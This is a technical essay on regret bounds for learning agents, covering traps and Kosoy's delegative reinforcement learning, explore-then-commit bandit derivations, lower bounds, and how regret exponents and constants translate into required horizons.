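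That record comes from a world that survived the experiments, so it is weak evidence about the next irreversible decision. Kosoy also conceded that people may not meet existential risks in an order that always lets them learn how to avoid each one in time. Assuming that they do is an assumption about the prior as a whole, and it may just amount to assuming that the prior is learnable. Taylor seems to be right that no regret bound can help with a decision that really resembles the two buttons, but Kosoy's reply shows why one might still want such bounds for all other decisions.

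Another suggestion in the same exchange was to consider only environments in which some base policy avoids traps. Kosoy noted that this condition is not very informative by itself, because for any learnable class the learning algorithm can serve as its own base policy. It becomes informative when the base policy is one the designer already has, such as a human expert.

### Delegating to an advisor

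Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning gives the agent access to such an expert (MIRI 2019). Most earlier regret bounds either assumed that there were no traps or divided time into episodes, so that a fatal mistake in one episode did not affect the next. Kosoy points out that algorithms that rely on episodes, if they are general enough, eventually enter every trap they meet. That is unacceptable for a spacecraft or in surgery, unless the agent can learn in a simulation that captures everything that matters.

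As in the 2017 post, the agent can delegate any action to an advisor who never enters a trap. In every state, the advisor must also have a probability above some q > 0 of taking an action that is optimal for all sufficiently patient agents. After each delegation, the agent sees what the advisor did.

The advisor may otherwise be quite bad. With the bird's three levers, an advisor that picks at random satisfies both conditions for any q below 1/3, because bandits have no traps. A bird that always delegated to this advisor would have a regret of 1/3 at every γ. The agent therefore has to learn from the advisor without delegating to it for long.

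Each of the agent's N hypotheses describes both the environment and the advisor's behaviour in it. The agent draws a new hypothesis every T steps and discards those whose probability falls below a cut-off η, as in the 2017 version. To avoid traps, the agent checks before each action whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent acts on its own. Otherwise, it delegates. If the true hypothesis remains, any action that passes the check is safe, because the real advisor never enters a trap.

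In the Heaven-and-Hell pair, the advisor goes left under one hypothesis and right under the other. Whichever hypothesis the agent draws, the advisor would never take the planned action under the other one, so the agent delegates. The advisor then takes the correct action, which has probability zero under the false hypothesis, so the agent knows which environment it is in after a single step.

In general, the agent learns less than this from each delegation. But it delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so the advisor's choice gives it an amount of information at least proportional to ηq. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most a constant times ln N/(ηq).

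For A actions, and with τ again the average rate that measures the cost of non-fatal errors, the paper's main theorem bounds the average regret over the N hypotheses by a constant times

ηN + τ/T + √((1−γ)T·ln N/η) + (1−γ)T·ln N·(1/q + A)/η².

The term ηN accounts for the risk that the agent discards the true hypothesis. The term τ/T accounts for the poor positions in which intervals may end, and the square root accounts for time spent on wrong hypotheses. The last term accounts for the regret from delegating, on the cautious assumption that one delegation can spoil a whole interval.

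The designer chooses the cut-off η and the interval length T. A low cut-off makes the agent unlikely to discard the truth but leads to more delegation, while long intervals reduce τ/T but raise the two terms after it. If η is proportional to (1−γ)^(1/4) and T to (1−γ)^(−1/4), all four terms are proportional to (1−γ)^(1/4). No other pair of powers gives a higher exponent. To keep the first two terms within order (1−γ)^x, η must shrink at least as fast as (1−γ)^x and T must grow at least as fast as (1−γ)^(−x). The last term is then at least of order (1−γ)^(1−3x), which is within order (1−γ)^x only if x is at most 1/4.

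Going from the average over the N environments to the worst one adds a factor of N but keeps the exponent of 1/4. The total, unnormalised extra loss may grow like the three-quarters power of the horizon, while the number of delegations grows only like the quarter power. A more patient agent therefore delegates more times in total, but on a smaller share of its steps.

The theorem covers finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the hypotheses must include the true environment and the true advisor. The algorithm is not anytime, because η and T depend on γ. If someone deploys it for 10,000 steps and then decides to run it for 100 million, the cut-off will have been ten times too high, and the algorithm may already have discarded the true hypothesis. Michael Cohen, commenting on the 2017 post, suspected that the theorem was also restricted to environments where every state can be reached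 from every other, because the proofs remark that all states may be assumed reachable from the starting point. That condition is weaker, and the Heaven-and-Hell pair satisfies it, because heaven and hell are both reachable from the first step, though neither is reachable from the other.

The condition that the advisor never enters a trap is defined in the limit, so it has the same oddity as the heat death. If heaven closes after a billion steps, no action is a trap, and an advisor that chooses at random between heaven and hell satisfies the condition. The theorem remains true because τ accounts for the billion steps. With a constant of 1, the bound then exceeds 1 at every horizon below a billion steps, so it gives no guarantee while the choice matters.

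The same condition requires that the advisor never enter a trap. Suppose an advisor enters a trap once in 10,000 delegations, and the number of delegations is the quarter power of the horizon. The chance of ruin is then 0.1% at a horizon of 10,000 steps, 1% at 100 million and 63% at 10^16. An agent with a modest horizon can tolerate a small fixed rate of error, but as the horizon grows, the chance of ruin approaches one and regret doesn't vanish. In a related setting where the agent doesn't see the rewards, Kosoy permits such errors if they become rarer as the horizon h grows. The probability of a fatal action has to fall faster than e^(−h^(2/3)), which is about e^(−100) for a horizon of 1,000 steps. Kosoy calls the assumptions about the advisor in that setting unrealistically strong.

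An advisor can also become unreliable, for instance if someone tampers with its communication channel. Kosoy proved the same exponent in 2017 for environments with such corrupt states, provided that the advisor never leads the agent from an uncorrupt state into a corrupt one and that the agent can do nearly as well without entering any corrupt state. For the setting with hidden rewards, Kosoy defined corruption more generally as an event that some nearly optimal policy family avoids for much longer than its horizon, with a probability that tends to one. According to a comment on that definition, it matters only for failures that do lasting damage. For example, if someone throws a brick at the agent on its second step and the agent could dodge it, being hit is avoidable. But a policy family that never dodges can still have vanishing regret, because one injury is a fixed loss.

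## Deriving a rate of regret decay for a choice between two options

Where there are no traps, a learning agent can lose reward only by spending time on worse options or by settling on the wrong one. For two levers, a few lines of algebra bound both losses.

Suppose each lever gives independent rewards between 0 and 1 from a fixed distribution, and let the loss be 1 minus the reward. The levers' expected rewards differ by a gap Δ. The bird alternates between the levers until it has tried each one m times, then uses only the one with the higher observed average from then on. This policy is called explore-then-commit. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) gives the example of a company that tests two website layouts on its users and then keeps the one that seems more profitable.

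### The bound for a given number of trials

The best policy always uses the better lever, so the bird's regret is Δ times the expected share of the discount weight on steps where it uses the worse one.

During the trials, the bird uses the worse lever m times. Each step has a weight of at most 1−γ, so the trials add at most m(1−γ)Δ to the regret. After the trials, the bird incurs regret only if it has kept the worse lever. The remaining steps have a total weight of at most 1, so they add at most Δ times the probability that it kept the worse lever.

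Hoeffding's inequality bounds that probability. If n independent numbers lie between 0 and 1, their average exceeds its expected value by a or more with probability at most exp(−2na²). *Fractional Moments on Bandit Problems* (2012) states the inequality for numbers with a common mean, but it also holds for independent numbers with different means.

To apply it, list the m rewards from the worse lever and, for each reward r from the better lever, the number 1−r. The average of these 2m numbers has an expected value of (1−Δ)/2. The bird can choose the worse lever only if the average reaches 1/2, which is Δ/2 too high. With n = 2m and a = Δ/2, the probability is at most exp(−mΔ²). Therefore

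Reg ≤ m(1−γ)Δ + Δ·exp(−mΔ²).

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) derives a similar bound with exp(−mΔ²/4), which has the same rate but a worse constant. Its proof allows numbers between −1 and 1, which doubles the range and quadruples the number of trials needed for the same guarantee.

### When the agent knows the gap

One more trial of each lever adds (1−γ)Δ to the first term and takes about Δ³·exp(−mΔ²) off the second. Setting these equal gives the best m, and substituting it gives the bound:

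m = ln(Δ²/(1−γ))/Δ², and Reg ≤ ((1−γ)/Δ)·(1 + ln(Δ²/(1−γ))).

Rounding m up to a whole number adds at most (1−γ)Δ. For a gap of 0.1, the numbers are as follows.

| Time discount γ | Effective horizon | Trials of each lever | Regret from the trials | Regret from a wrong choice | Total bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 230 | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.033 |
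| 0.99999 | 100,000 | 691 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 |

At a horizon of 100 steps, the bound is uninformative. The formula recommends no trials, and the bound of 0.1 equals the regret of a bird that always uses the worse lever. When the horizon grows from 1,000 to 100,000 steps, the number of trials only triples and the bound falls by a factor of about 42.

The bound is also rather loose. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.55, the other with probability 0.45, and both otherwise give nothing. After 230 trials of each, the bird has about a 1.6% chance of choosing the wrong lever, by a normal approximation, while Hoeffding's inequality only guarantees that this chance is at most 10%. The bird's actual regret at a horizon of 1,000 is therefore about 0.019, compared with the bound's 0.033. Even at a horizon of 100, trying each lever twenty times would reduce regret from the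 0.05 of a coin flip to about 0.034, but the bound is too loose to show this.

A fixed number of trials is inefficient, because the bird sometimes has clear evidence early. Garivier and colleagues calculated how much an agent can reduce its regret by ending the trials once the evidence is clear enough, or by never committing to one lever. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, total regret over a long horizon of T steps is close to a constant times (ln T)/Δ. The table gives the best possible constant for policies that keep regret small for every pair of levers under consideration.

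| | Fixed number of trials | Trials until the evidence is strong enough, then commit | Free to switch at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap known | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Gap unknown | Not possible | 4 | 2 |

Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 1/2, which divides these constants by four. The 4 for a known gap and a fixed number of trials becomes 1, which matches the leading term of the derivation above. The best policy that can switch freely would have an eighth of that regret. Committing only once doubles the constant when the gap is unknown. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) reduces it from 4 to 2 by having the agent retest the rejected lever before it commits for good.

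### When the agent does not know the gap

An agent rarely knows how much its options differ before trying them. With a fixed number of trials, its regret can still vanish, but more slowly than if it achieved logarithmic regret. Garivier and colleagues call a fixed number of trials "hopeless" in this case, but they mean hopeless for achieving logarithmic regret.

Let m = (1−γ)^(−2/3), which is 100 trials of each lever at a horizon of 1,000 steps and 10,000 at a million. The gap is at most 1, so the trials add at most m(1−γ) = (1−γ)^(1/3). The regret from a wrong choice, Δ·exp(−mΔ²), is largest when Δ = 1/√(2m), where it equals about 0.43/√m, or 0.43(1−γ)^(1/3). Together,

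Reg ≤ 1.43·(1−γ)^(1/3) for every gap Δ.

This comes to 0.14 at γ = 0.999 and 0.014 at γ = 0.999999, so reducing the regret tenfold requires a horizon a thousand times longer.

No other fixed number of trials improves the exponent. If one lever always pays and the other never does, the bird wastes about m steps on the worse one, although a single trial of each would have been enough. If instead the levers pay about half the time and the gap is 1/√(2m), the bird still chooses wrongly about one time in six, which adds roughly 0.11/√m to its regret. Raising m increases the regret in the first case and reduces it in the second, and the two are of the same order only when m is proportional to (1−γ)^(−2/3). *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) balances the same two sources of regret over T steps and gets a total of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Dividing by T gives the same exponent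 of one third.

The uniform bound can be much higher than the actual regret for a particular pair of levers. With a gap of 0.1 and a horizon of a million steps, 10,000 trials of each lever make a wrong choice practically impossible, and the trials add at most 0.001 to the regret. This is well below the uniform bound of 0.014, but still ten times the 0.0001 that an agent could guarantee if it knew the gap.

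### Letting the evidence decide when to stop

It would be better to use few trials when the gap between the levers is large and many when it is small. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* analyses a rule that alternates between the levers until one is clearly better. A version for discounting goes as follows.

After n trials of each lever, the bird compares the two averages and stops if they differ by more than √(c/n), where c = ln(2h³) and h is the effective horizon. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed difference is off from the true one by more than √(c/n) with probability at most 2e^(−c) = 1/h³. The chance of such an error for some n up to h² is therefore at most 1/h, and later steps have practically no weight.

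Suppose, then, that the observed difference is always within √(c/n) of the true one. The bird can't stop with the wrong lever ahead. It must also have stopped once the gap exceeds 2√(c/n), which happens after about 4c/Δ² trials of each. Those trials add about 4c(1−γ)/Δ to the regret. The total can't exceed about Δ/2 either, because the bird uses the worse lever on at most half of its steps, so

Reg ≤ about the smaller of Δ/2 and 4c(1−γ)/Δ.

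The worst gap makes these equal, which gives a uniform bound of √(2c(1−γ)). This bound is proportional to √(1−γ) apart from the slowly growing factor c.

| Effective horizon | Uniform bound with a fixed number of trials | Uniform bound with adaptive stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 30,000 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| 1 million | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| 1 billion | 0.0014 | 0.0004 |

At horizons below about 30,000 steps, the method with the better rate has the worse bound, so someone choosing by guarantees alone would choose the fixed schedule for an agent with a horizon of 1,000 steps. Both bounds are loose, so the method with the better rate may not perform worse at these horizons.

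The better exponent requires this adaptation. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) notes that if the schedule of trials ignores their results, total regret can't be brought below about T^(2/3), even if the agent spreads its trials over its whole life instead of doing them all at the start.

### Why no method does better uniformly

Some gaps are too small to detect within the horizon but still large enough to matter. To see how much regret they cause, we can compare two environments. In one, the left lever gives a reward with probability (1+Δ)/2 and the right lever with probability (1−Δ)/2. In the other, these probabilities are swapped.

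Let d(t) be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two environments give to any event in the first t steps. The bird's choice at the next step depends on those t steps. If it chooses right with probability p in the first environment, it chooses right with probability at most p + d(t) in the second, and so chooses left there with probability at least 1 − p − d(t). Choosing right is a mistake in the first environment and choosing left is a mistake in the second, so the two probabilities of a mistake add up to at least 1 − d(t).

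For a small gap, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality shows that d(t) is at most about Δ√t. The square root appears because the evidence grows in proportion to t while the random fluctuations grow in proportion to √t. Averaged over the discount weights, √t is at most √h. The bird's regrets in the two environments thus add up to at least about

Δ(1 − Δ√h).

If Δ = 1/(2√h), this is 1/(4√h), so the regret in at least one of the environments is about √(1−γ)/8 or more. At a horizon of 1,000 steps, the gap is 0.016 and this bound is 0.004. At a million steps, the gap is 0.0005 and the bound is 0.000125. Smaller gaps are harder to detect but cause less regret, and much larger ones can be detected soon enough to limit the regret.

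The argument doesn't depend on how the bird chooses, so it applies to every policy, including one designed for this γ and this pair of environments. Adaptive stopping therefore has the best possible uniform rate, apart from the logarithmic factor. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* proves the corresponding result that with K levers, total regret over T steps is at least of order √(KT) in some environment. Finding one slightly better lever among many takes longer because the agent has to test each of them.

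Chen and Lu (2023), in *Little Exploration is All You Need*, extend lower bounds to discounting with the same inequality that earlier bounded regret over the first effective horizon. It turns a lower bound of order √h on total regret into one of order √(1−γ) on normalised regret. They say they knew of no earlier work on bandits that studied discounted regret for all discounts, especially in the limit as the discount approaches one. John Gittins had found the optimal policy for discounted bandits in the 1970s, but his result assumed a fixed discount and a given prior.

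### A fast pointwise rate and a slower uniform one

For any one pair of levers, regret can fall much faster than the square root of 1−γ. With adaptive stopping, once γ is close enough to 1, the bound for a fixed gap Δ is 4c(1−γ)/Δ, which is nearly proportional to 1−γ. How close γ must be depends on the gap.

| Gap Δ | Bound at a horizon of 10,000 | At 1 million | At 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
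| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0017 | 0.00002 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Worst gap at that horizon | 0.075 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

The bound has begun its fast decline by a million steps when the gap is 0.1, but with a gap of 0.001 it has not fallen even at 100 million steps and still equals the regret of a bird that never stops alternating. The worst gap shrinks as the horizon grows, so the bound in the last row falls only at the slower, uniform rate. All four rows describe the same policy family and the same class of environments.

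A designer who knows that the gap is at least 0.1 can therefore rely on the fast rate. Without that knowledge, the designer can rely only on the rate in the last row, although a very small gap also limits how much the agent can lose. The logarithm in the pointwise rate is unavoidable for policies that do well on every pair of levers. Chen and Lu show this for discounted regret, building on Lai and Robbins's 1985 theorem for undiscounted regret.

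A smaller class can be easier still. Suppose the bird knows that one lever gives a reward with probability 0.55 and the other with probability 0.45, but not which is which. Every step is now informative whichever lever it uses, because a reward from the left lever and a failure of the right one both suggest that left is better. Each result points to the better lever with probability 0.55. If the bird always uses the lever that most results have pointed to, Hoeffding's inequality bounds its chance of choosing the worse lever after t steps by exp(−0.005t). Adding up the expected losses gives a total of at most about 20, however long the bird lives, so knowing the two reward probabilities removes the logarithm. The bird's normalised regret is at most about 20(1−γ), or 0.0002 at a horizon of 100,000, a quarter of the 0.0008 from explore-then-commit.

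This majority rule is one policy for all values of γ, but explore-then-commit has to change with γ. The plan with 230 trials was best for a gap of 0.1 at a horizon of 1,000. At a horizon of 100,000, its bound is 0.010, about 13 times the bound for the best plan for that horizon, because its risk of a wrong choice doesn't shrink as the horizon grows. As γ approaches one, its actual regret with the 0.55 and 0.45 levers approaches 0.0016 rather than zero. The plan with 691 trials explores too long for a horizon of 1,000. Its trials would outlast the effective horizon, and its bound is 0.069, compared with 0.033 for the plan with 230 trials.

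An agent that doesn't know its horizon can avoid the problem by never committing to one lever. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* describes one method that tries a random lever with a probability that falls roughly as t^(−1/3), and shows that it matches the T^(2/3) rate at every T. Another method, UCB1, always uses the lever with the highest plausible average given the data so far. A version that needs no horizon achieves the square-root rate up to logarithmic factors.

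The usual proof that bandits are learnable contains none of these numbers. For two levers, it works with any m that grows without limit but more slowly than the horizon, even if the bound on regret then shrinks very slowly. With m = ln h and a gap of 0.1, the bound on the regret from a wrong choice is 0.1·h^(−0.01), and halving it takes a horizon 2^100 times as long. With m = h/ln h, the trials take up about 2/ln h of the horizon, and halving their contribution to the bound means squaring the horizon.

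## Judging how fast regret falls

Most regret bounds with a rate have the form C(1−γ)^α, where a larger exponent α means regret falls faster. Such a bound is at most ε once the effective horizon h reaches (C/ε)^(1/α). The table gives these horizons for ε = 0.01, along with those for a much slower, logarithmic rate.

| Bound on regret | Horizon needed if C = 1 | Horizon needed if C = 10 | Total extra loss allowed at that horizon if C = 1 |
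|---|---|---|---|
| C(1−γ)^(1/2) | 10^4 | 10^6 | 100 |
| C(1−γ)^(1/3) | 10^6 | 10^9 | 10,000 |
| C(1−γ)^(1/4) | 10^8 | 10^12 | 1 million |
| C/ln h | about 10^43 | about 10^434 | about 10^41 |

If an agent makes one decision an hour and C = 1, the first three horizons are about 14 months, 114 years and 11,400 years. The constant matters more when the exponent is small. Multiplying C by ten makes the horizon 100 times longer at an exponent of 1/2, but 10,000 times longer at 1/4. A logarithmic rate is enough for learnability, but its horizon of 10^43 steps is too long for any agent to reach.

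A bound of C(1−γ)^α also allows the total extra loss, shown in the last column, to grow without limit, like C·h^(1−α). Each doubling of the horizon raises the allowed total by 41% at an exponent of 1/2 and by 68% at 1/4. This may not matter to a bird that goes hungry for 100 steps out of 10,000. But if each unit of loss is an injured patient, an agent with a longer horizon may injure more people, even though they are a smaller share of those it treats. Vanishing regret alone doesn't limit the number of injuries, but a bound proportional to 1−γ does. The bird that knew both payout probabilities had such a bound, and its total extra loss was at most about 20.

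### Questions to ask of a bound

The constant in a regret bound usually contains other quantities, and some of them affect the horizon more than the exponent does.

| Question | Effect on the horizon |
|---|---|
| What is the exponent? | If C = 1, going from 1/2 to 1/4 squares the horizon. |
| What is the constant? | Doubling it multiplies the horizon by 4 at an exponent of 1/2, and by 16 at 1/4. |
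| How does the bound depend on the number of hypotheses N? | If regret is proportional to √(ln N·(1−γ)), going from a thousand hypotheses to a million doubles the horizon. In Kosoy's delegative bound, it multiplies the horizon by about 10^18. |
| How does it depend on the number of states and the time to move between them? | In the best general bounds, the horizon is proportional to states × actions × travel time. |
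| Is it pointwise or uniform? | With a pointwise bound, the horizon depends on which environment is the real one. |
| From what horizon does the rate hold? | Before that point, other terms may dominate the bound. |
| How far is it from the lower bound? | The gap shows how much a better algorithm or proof could still shorten the horizon. |
| Can the agent compute the policy? | If not, the bound applies to some other agent. |

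Comparing the constants of two bounds directly can also mislead. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) treats constants as comparable only if both bounds hold on average or both hold with high probability. The bounds must also have the same logarithmic factor, depend on the environment in the same way, hold from the same horizon and assume the same prior knowledge.

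### A learnable class without a common rate

Suppose the bird has two levers, labelled 0 and 1, and gets no food until its latest presses spell out a secret binary password. After that, it has food forever. The class contains one environment for each finite binary string, so the password can be arbitrarily long.

Any finite subset of this class is learnable, because the bird can try a finite list of passwords one after another. The earlier theorem on countable classes then implies that the whole class is learnable. The bird can learn it with a single policy of trying all strings of length 1, then all strings of length 2, and so on, which reaches any given password after a fixed delay.

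At any fixed horizon, however, the bird is unlikely to find most passwords. It learns from a failed attempt only that the string is wrong, and each step completes at most one new string of a given length. There are about 1.07 billion 30-bit passwords, so a bird with a mean lifetime of a million steps has at most about a 0.1% chance of finding a random one before it dies, whatever its policy. The table gives the lowest possible regret, averaged over all passwords of a given length, for a bird that knows the length.

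| Password length | Lowest average regret at a horizon of 1 million | Horizon needed for an average regret of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.0005 | 51,000 |
| 20 bits | 0.38 | 52 million |
| 30 bits | 0.999 | 53 billion |
| 40 bits | 0.999999 | 55 trillion |

Each extra bit in the password doubles the horizon the bird needs. The class contains passwords of every length, so the largest regret over the class is practically 1 at every γ, and regret has no uniform rate of decrease over the class.

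The proof of the countable-class theorem joins policy families for ever larger finite parts of the class. Suppose that for each n, some family has regret at most K_n·h^(−1/4) in the first n environments, where K_n increases without limit as n grows. Let the combined family cover the first n environments only once ln h exceeds K_n. Its regret in environment e_k is then at most (ln h)·h^(−1/4) once ln h exceeds K_k. This bound has almost the same rate as the original, but the horizon at which it starts to hold depends on the environment. That horizon is about 22,000 steps if K_k = 10, and about 10^43 if K_k = 100.

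Bayesian regret gives a single rate for a countable class, but this rate depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the bird tries short passwords first, and all passwords of the same length are equally likely.

- If length k has a total weight of 1/2^k, the Bayesian regret at a horizon of a million steps is about 0.00003, and it falls almost in proportion to 1/h.
- If length k has a total weight of 1/(k(k+1)), the Bayesian regret at the same horizon is about 0.05. It falls roughly like 1/log₂ h, so it reaches 0.01 only at a horizon of about 10^30.

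The bird, its policy and the class are the same in both cases, and a 30-bit password is equally hard to find. But the first prior gives long passwords so little weight that failing to find them hardly affects the average. A fast rate for Bayesian regret is therefore informative only if the prior gives realistic weight to environments that are hard to learn.

### Rates for communicating environments

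The best-studied rates beyond bandits are for communicating Markov decision processes, where the agent can get from any state to any other. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, and D the diameter, which is the average time the fastest route takes between the two states that are furthest apart. Researchers usually bound the total regret over T steps, relative to the best long-run average. If this total is C√T at every T, the discounted regret is about C√(1−γ), apart from the small difference between the long-run and discounted comparators.

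Jaksch, Ortner and Auer proved in 2010 that every algorithm has an expected total regret of at least 0.015√(DSAT) in some environment with the given S, A and D. The result requires, among other conditions, at least ten states, at least ten actions and T ≥ DSA. Shihab and colleagues raise the constant using a family of environments that also shows where the factors in the bound come from. Each environment pairs bad states, which give no reward, with good states, which give full reward. The agent has roughly SA/2 actions to test. All but one lead from a bad state to its good partner with the same probability p, about 2/D, and the remaining action has a slightly higher probability, p + x.

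Ignoring constants, detecting this difference takes p/x² trials, but the agent can try each action only T/(SA) times, so a difference of √(SA/(DT)) can go unnoticed. Using the better action would improve the average reward by x/p, or √(DSA/T) per step, which adds up to √(DSAT) over T steps. A large diameter slows learning here because the event that distinguishes the actions is rare.

The new constant ranges from 0.0152 to 0.0291. The highest value applies to environments with at least 100 states and 100 actions, a large diameter and a long horizon. Because the horizon depends on the square of the constant, a constant 94% higher makes the unavoidable learning time almost four times as long.

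Upper bounds often replace the diameter D with the span B, the largest difference that the starting state can make to total reward under the best policy. B is never more than D. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, compare the existing algorithms and introduce a new one, FOCUS. The table compares the guarantees for environments with ten states, ten actions, and a diameter and span of 20. It sets all the constants and logarithmic factors in the upper bounds to one, which makes the bounds look better than they are.

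| Result | Total regret over T steps | Steps until average regret is at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound of Jaksch, Ortner and Auer | at least 0.015√(DSAT) | at least 4,500 |
| FOCUS, if the agent knows the span | √(BSAT) + BS²A | 24 million |
| Version of FOCUS for an unknown span | √(BSAT) + B²S³A | 500 million |
| UCRL2 (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer) | DS√(AT) | 4 billion |
| PMEVI-DT (Boone and Zhang) | √(BSAT) + BS^(5/2)A^(3/2)T^(9/20) | about 2 × 10^13 |

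PMEVI-DT was the only earlier algorithm that was computationally efficient and had the optimal rate, which UCRL2 lacks. In this example, however, the bound for UCRL2 reaches 0.01 several thousand times sooner, because the second term in the bound for PMEVI-DT has a very large coefficient and grows only slightly more slowly than √T. The bounds cross at about 10^50 steps, and PMEVI-DT reaches the optimal rate only after B^10·S^40·A^20 steps, or about 10^73. Zamir and colleagues call this delay the burn-in cost. For FOCUS, it is BS³A steps, or 200,000 here, if the agent knows the span.

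If the agent doesn't know the span, the corresponding burn-in is B²S³A, or 4 million steps. Zamir and colleagues prove that part of this increase is unavoidable, since no algorithm can reduce the additional terms below the order of B²SA without knowing the span. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) has a related result for a learner with a simulator that can sample any action in any state. If the learner knows the span in advance, the number of samples it needs matches the lower bound for that span, up to constant factors. A method that works without this knowledge has a bound in terms of the diameter, which is generally larger than the span. These simulator results cover the number of samples and not the losses, so they don't bound the regret of an agent that has to learn while it acts.

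The omitted constants also matter. The published bound for UCRL2 is 34·D·S·√(AT·ln(T/δ)), which holds with probability 1−δ. With δ = 0.01, the bound on average regret falls to 0.01 only after about 1.7 × 10^14 steps, instead of the 4 billion in the table.

An easier environment can reduce the horizon again. The regret of FOCUS depends on how random the state transitions are. If they are deterministic, its total regret is at most about BSA, or 2,000 in the example, however long the agent runs. Average regret then falls to 0.01 within about 200,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. FOCUS sets its discount to γ = 1 − 1/T for a run of T steps, so it too uses a different policy for each horizon.

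All of these bounds grow with the number of states, which is enormous for any detailed description of the real world. For their agent with a rising discount factor, Dong and colleagues prove a bound that depends instead on the number of states the agent distinguishes and on how long it takes to evaluate the best policy it can represent. But the agent treats many different situations as the same, which causes errors that more data can't remove. Its average loss therefore levels off at a constant multiple of these errors, and its regret against the best possible policy may not vanish.

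### Rates when each hypothesis is a set of environments

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which specify only some regularities of the environment, are another response to the size of the real world. Kosoy (2024) proves regret rates for bandits with such hypotheses in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. Each hypothesis assigns every action a set of possible outcome distributions, and an adversary picks one distribution from the set in each round.

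Kosoy's algorithm follows the most optimistic hypothesis that the evidence still allows. It repeats the best action for that hypothesis until the results narrow the set of plausible hypotheses enough, then chooses again. Apart from logarithmic factors, its total regret over N rounds is at most about K√N, where K depends on the hypothesis class. If the class has a gap g between its hypotheses, like the gap between two levers, total regret is at most about K²·ln N/g.

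The second bound squares the coefficient, so it can stay above the first for many rounds despite its logarithmic rate. If K = 100 and g = 0.1, the K√N bound puts average regret below 1 after 10,000 rounds, but the logarithmic bound becomes lower only after about 400 million.

K contains the square of the dimension of the hypothesis space, so doubling the dimension makes the horizon 16 times longer. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* replaces the square with the dimension itself. In ten dimensions, this reduces the regret bound by a factor of about 10 and the horizon by a factor of about 100.

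Kosoy gives all the constants for one version of the theorem. If the hypothesis dimension and the number of possible outcomes are both 2 and the other characteristics of the class are 1, the bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 33 million rounds. The thesis also quotes a bound for a standard algorithm for ordinary bandits, and with two actions that bound falls below the largest possible regret after about 170 rounds. Some of the difference may come from the more general setting, but Kosoy's lower bounds are far below 33 million rounds for such small parameters.

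K also contains the reciprocal of what Kosoy calls the sine, a measure of the angle at which the linear conditions in a hypothesis meet the boundary of the set of possible outcomes. A lower bound in the thesis shows that some dependence on this angle is unavoidable. For one family of classes with D-dimensional actions, no algorithm can keep total regret below the order of N^((D−3)/(D−1)) as the angle approaches zero. With 11 dimensions this is N^0.8, and reaching an average regret of 0.01 takes at least about 2 million rounds. With 21 dimensions it is N^0.9, and reaching the same average takes at least about 5 × 10^12 rounds. No single √N bound holds for the whole family, although each class in it has its own.

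*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* also uses a stricter definition of "learnable", under which a class is learnable only if a single regret bound proportional to T^p, with p below 1, covers every hypothesis in it. The algorithm may still depend on T. Neither the passwords nor a class with a uniform rate of 1/ln h would be learnable under this definition. It rules out arbitrarily slow learning, although p can be as close to 1 as one likes.

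The paper uses a measure called the decision-estimation coefficient to determine which classes are learnable. Roughly, this is the regret an agent may have to accept while it can't distinguish the true hypothesis from its current beliefs to within ε. If the coefficient is proportional to a power of ε, the class has a power-law rate, provided that the agent can estimate the hypotheses well enough. But the upper and lower bounds are far apart. If the coefficient is proportional to √ε, the best total regret over T rounds is between T^(1/2) and T^(3/4). With constants of one, reaching an average regret of 0.01 could take anywhere from 10^4 to 10^8 rounds.

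The same paper applies its method to episodes in which an adversary has some influence over the transitions between states. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, total regret over T episodes is at most about H√(S³AT). The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3) but depended less strongly on the number of states. If the total reward per episode is at most about 1 for both bounds, the new bound is better only after about S⁷A episodes, which is 100 million for ten states and ten actions. With ten-step episodes, the new bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.01 per episode after about 10^10 episodes, and the old one after about 10^11.

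No one knows how to run the new algorithm efficiently, or whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the √T rate in this setting. The result therefore shows how much information an agent needs, but not what a real agent could compute.

The possible rates also depend on the comparator. The bound compares the agent with the best result it could guarantee against the adversary. Researchers who study adversaries usually compare the agent with the best policy in hindsight instead, and under that comparison some environments of this kind force regret that is exponential in the length of an episode.

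### How much slack is acceptable

In the comments on the 2018 agenda, one reader argued that intelligence is a collection of many innovations, each slightly improving performance on a fairly broad range of tasks. Kosoy replied that only a few of them are probably important if one judges performance qualitatively, meaning running time up to a polynomial and regret up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy compared this to the human body plan, in which a spine, jointed limbs, and hands with fingers are probably enough for almost every physical task that people can do, and the other details make the body more efficient.

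This standard is reasonable for a theory of what intelligence is, but too loose for choosing an agent. If a regret bound of (1−γ)^(1/2) gains a factor of ln h, the horizon needed for a regret of 0.01 rises from 10,000 steps to about 2 million. With one decision an hour, that is a rise from 14 months to 240 years. Kosoy tolerates polynomial factors only in running time. This doesn't make regret exponents of 1/2 and 1/4 equivalent, and it doesn't extend to algorithms that take exponential time.

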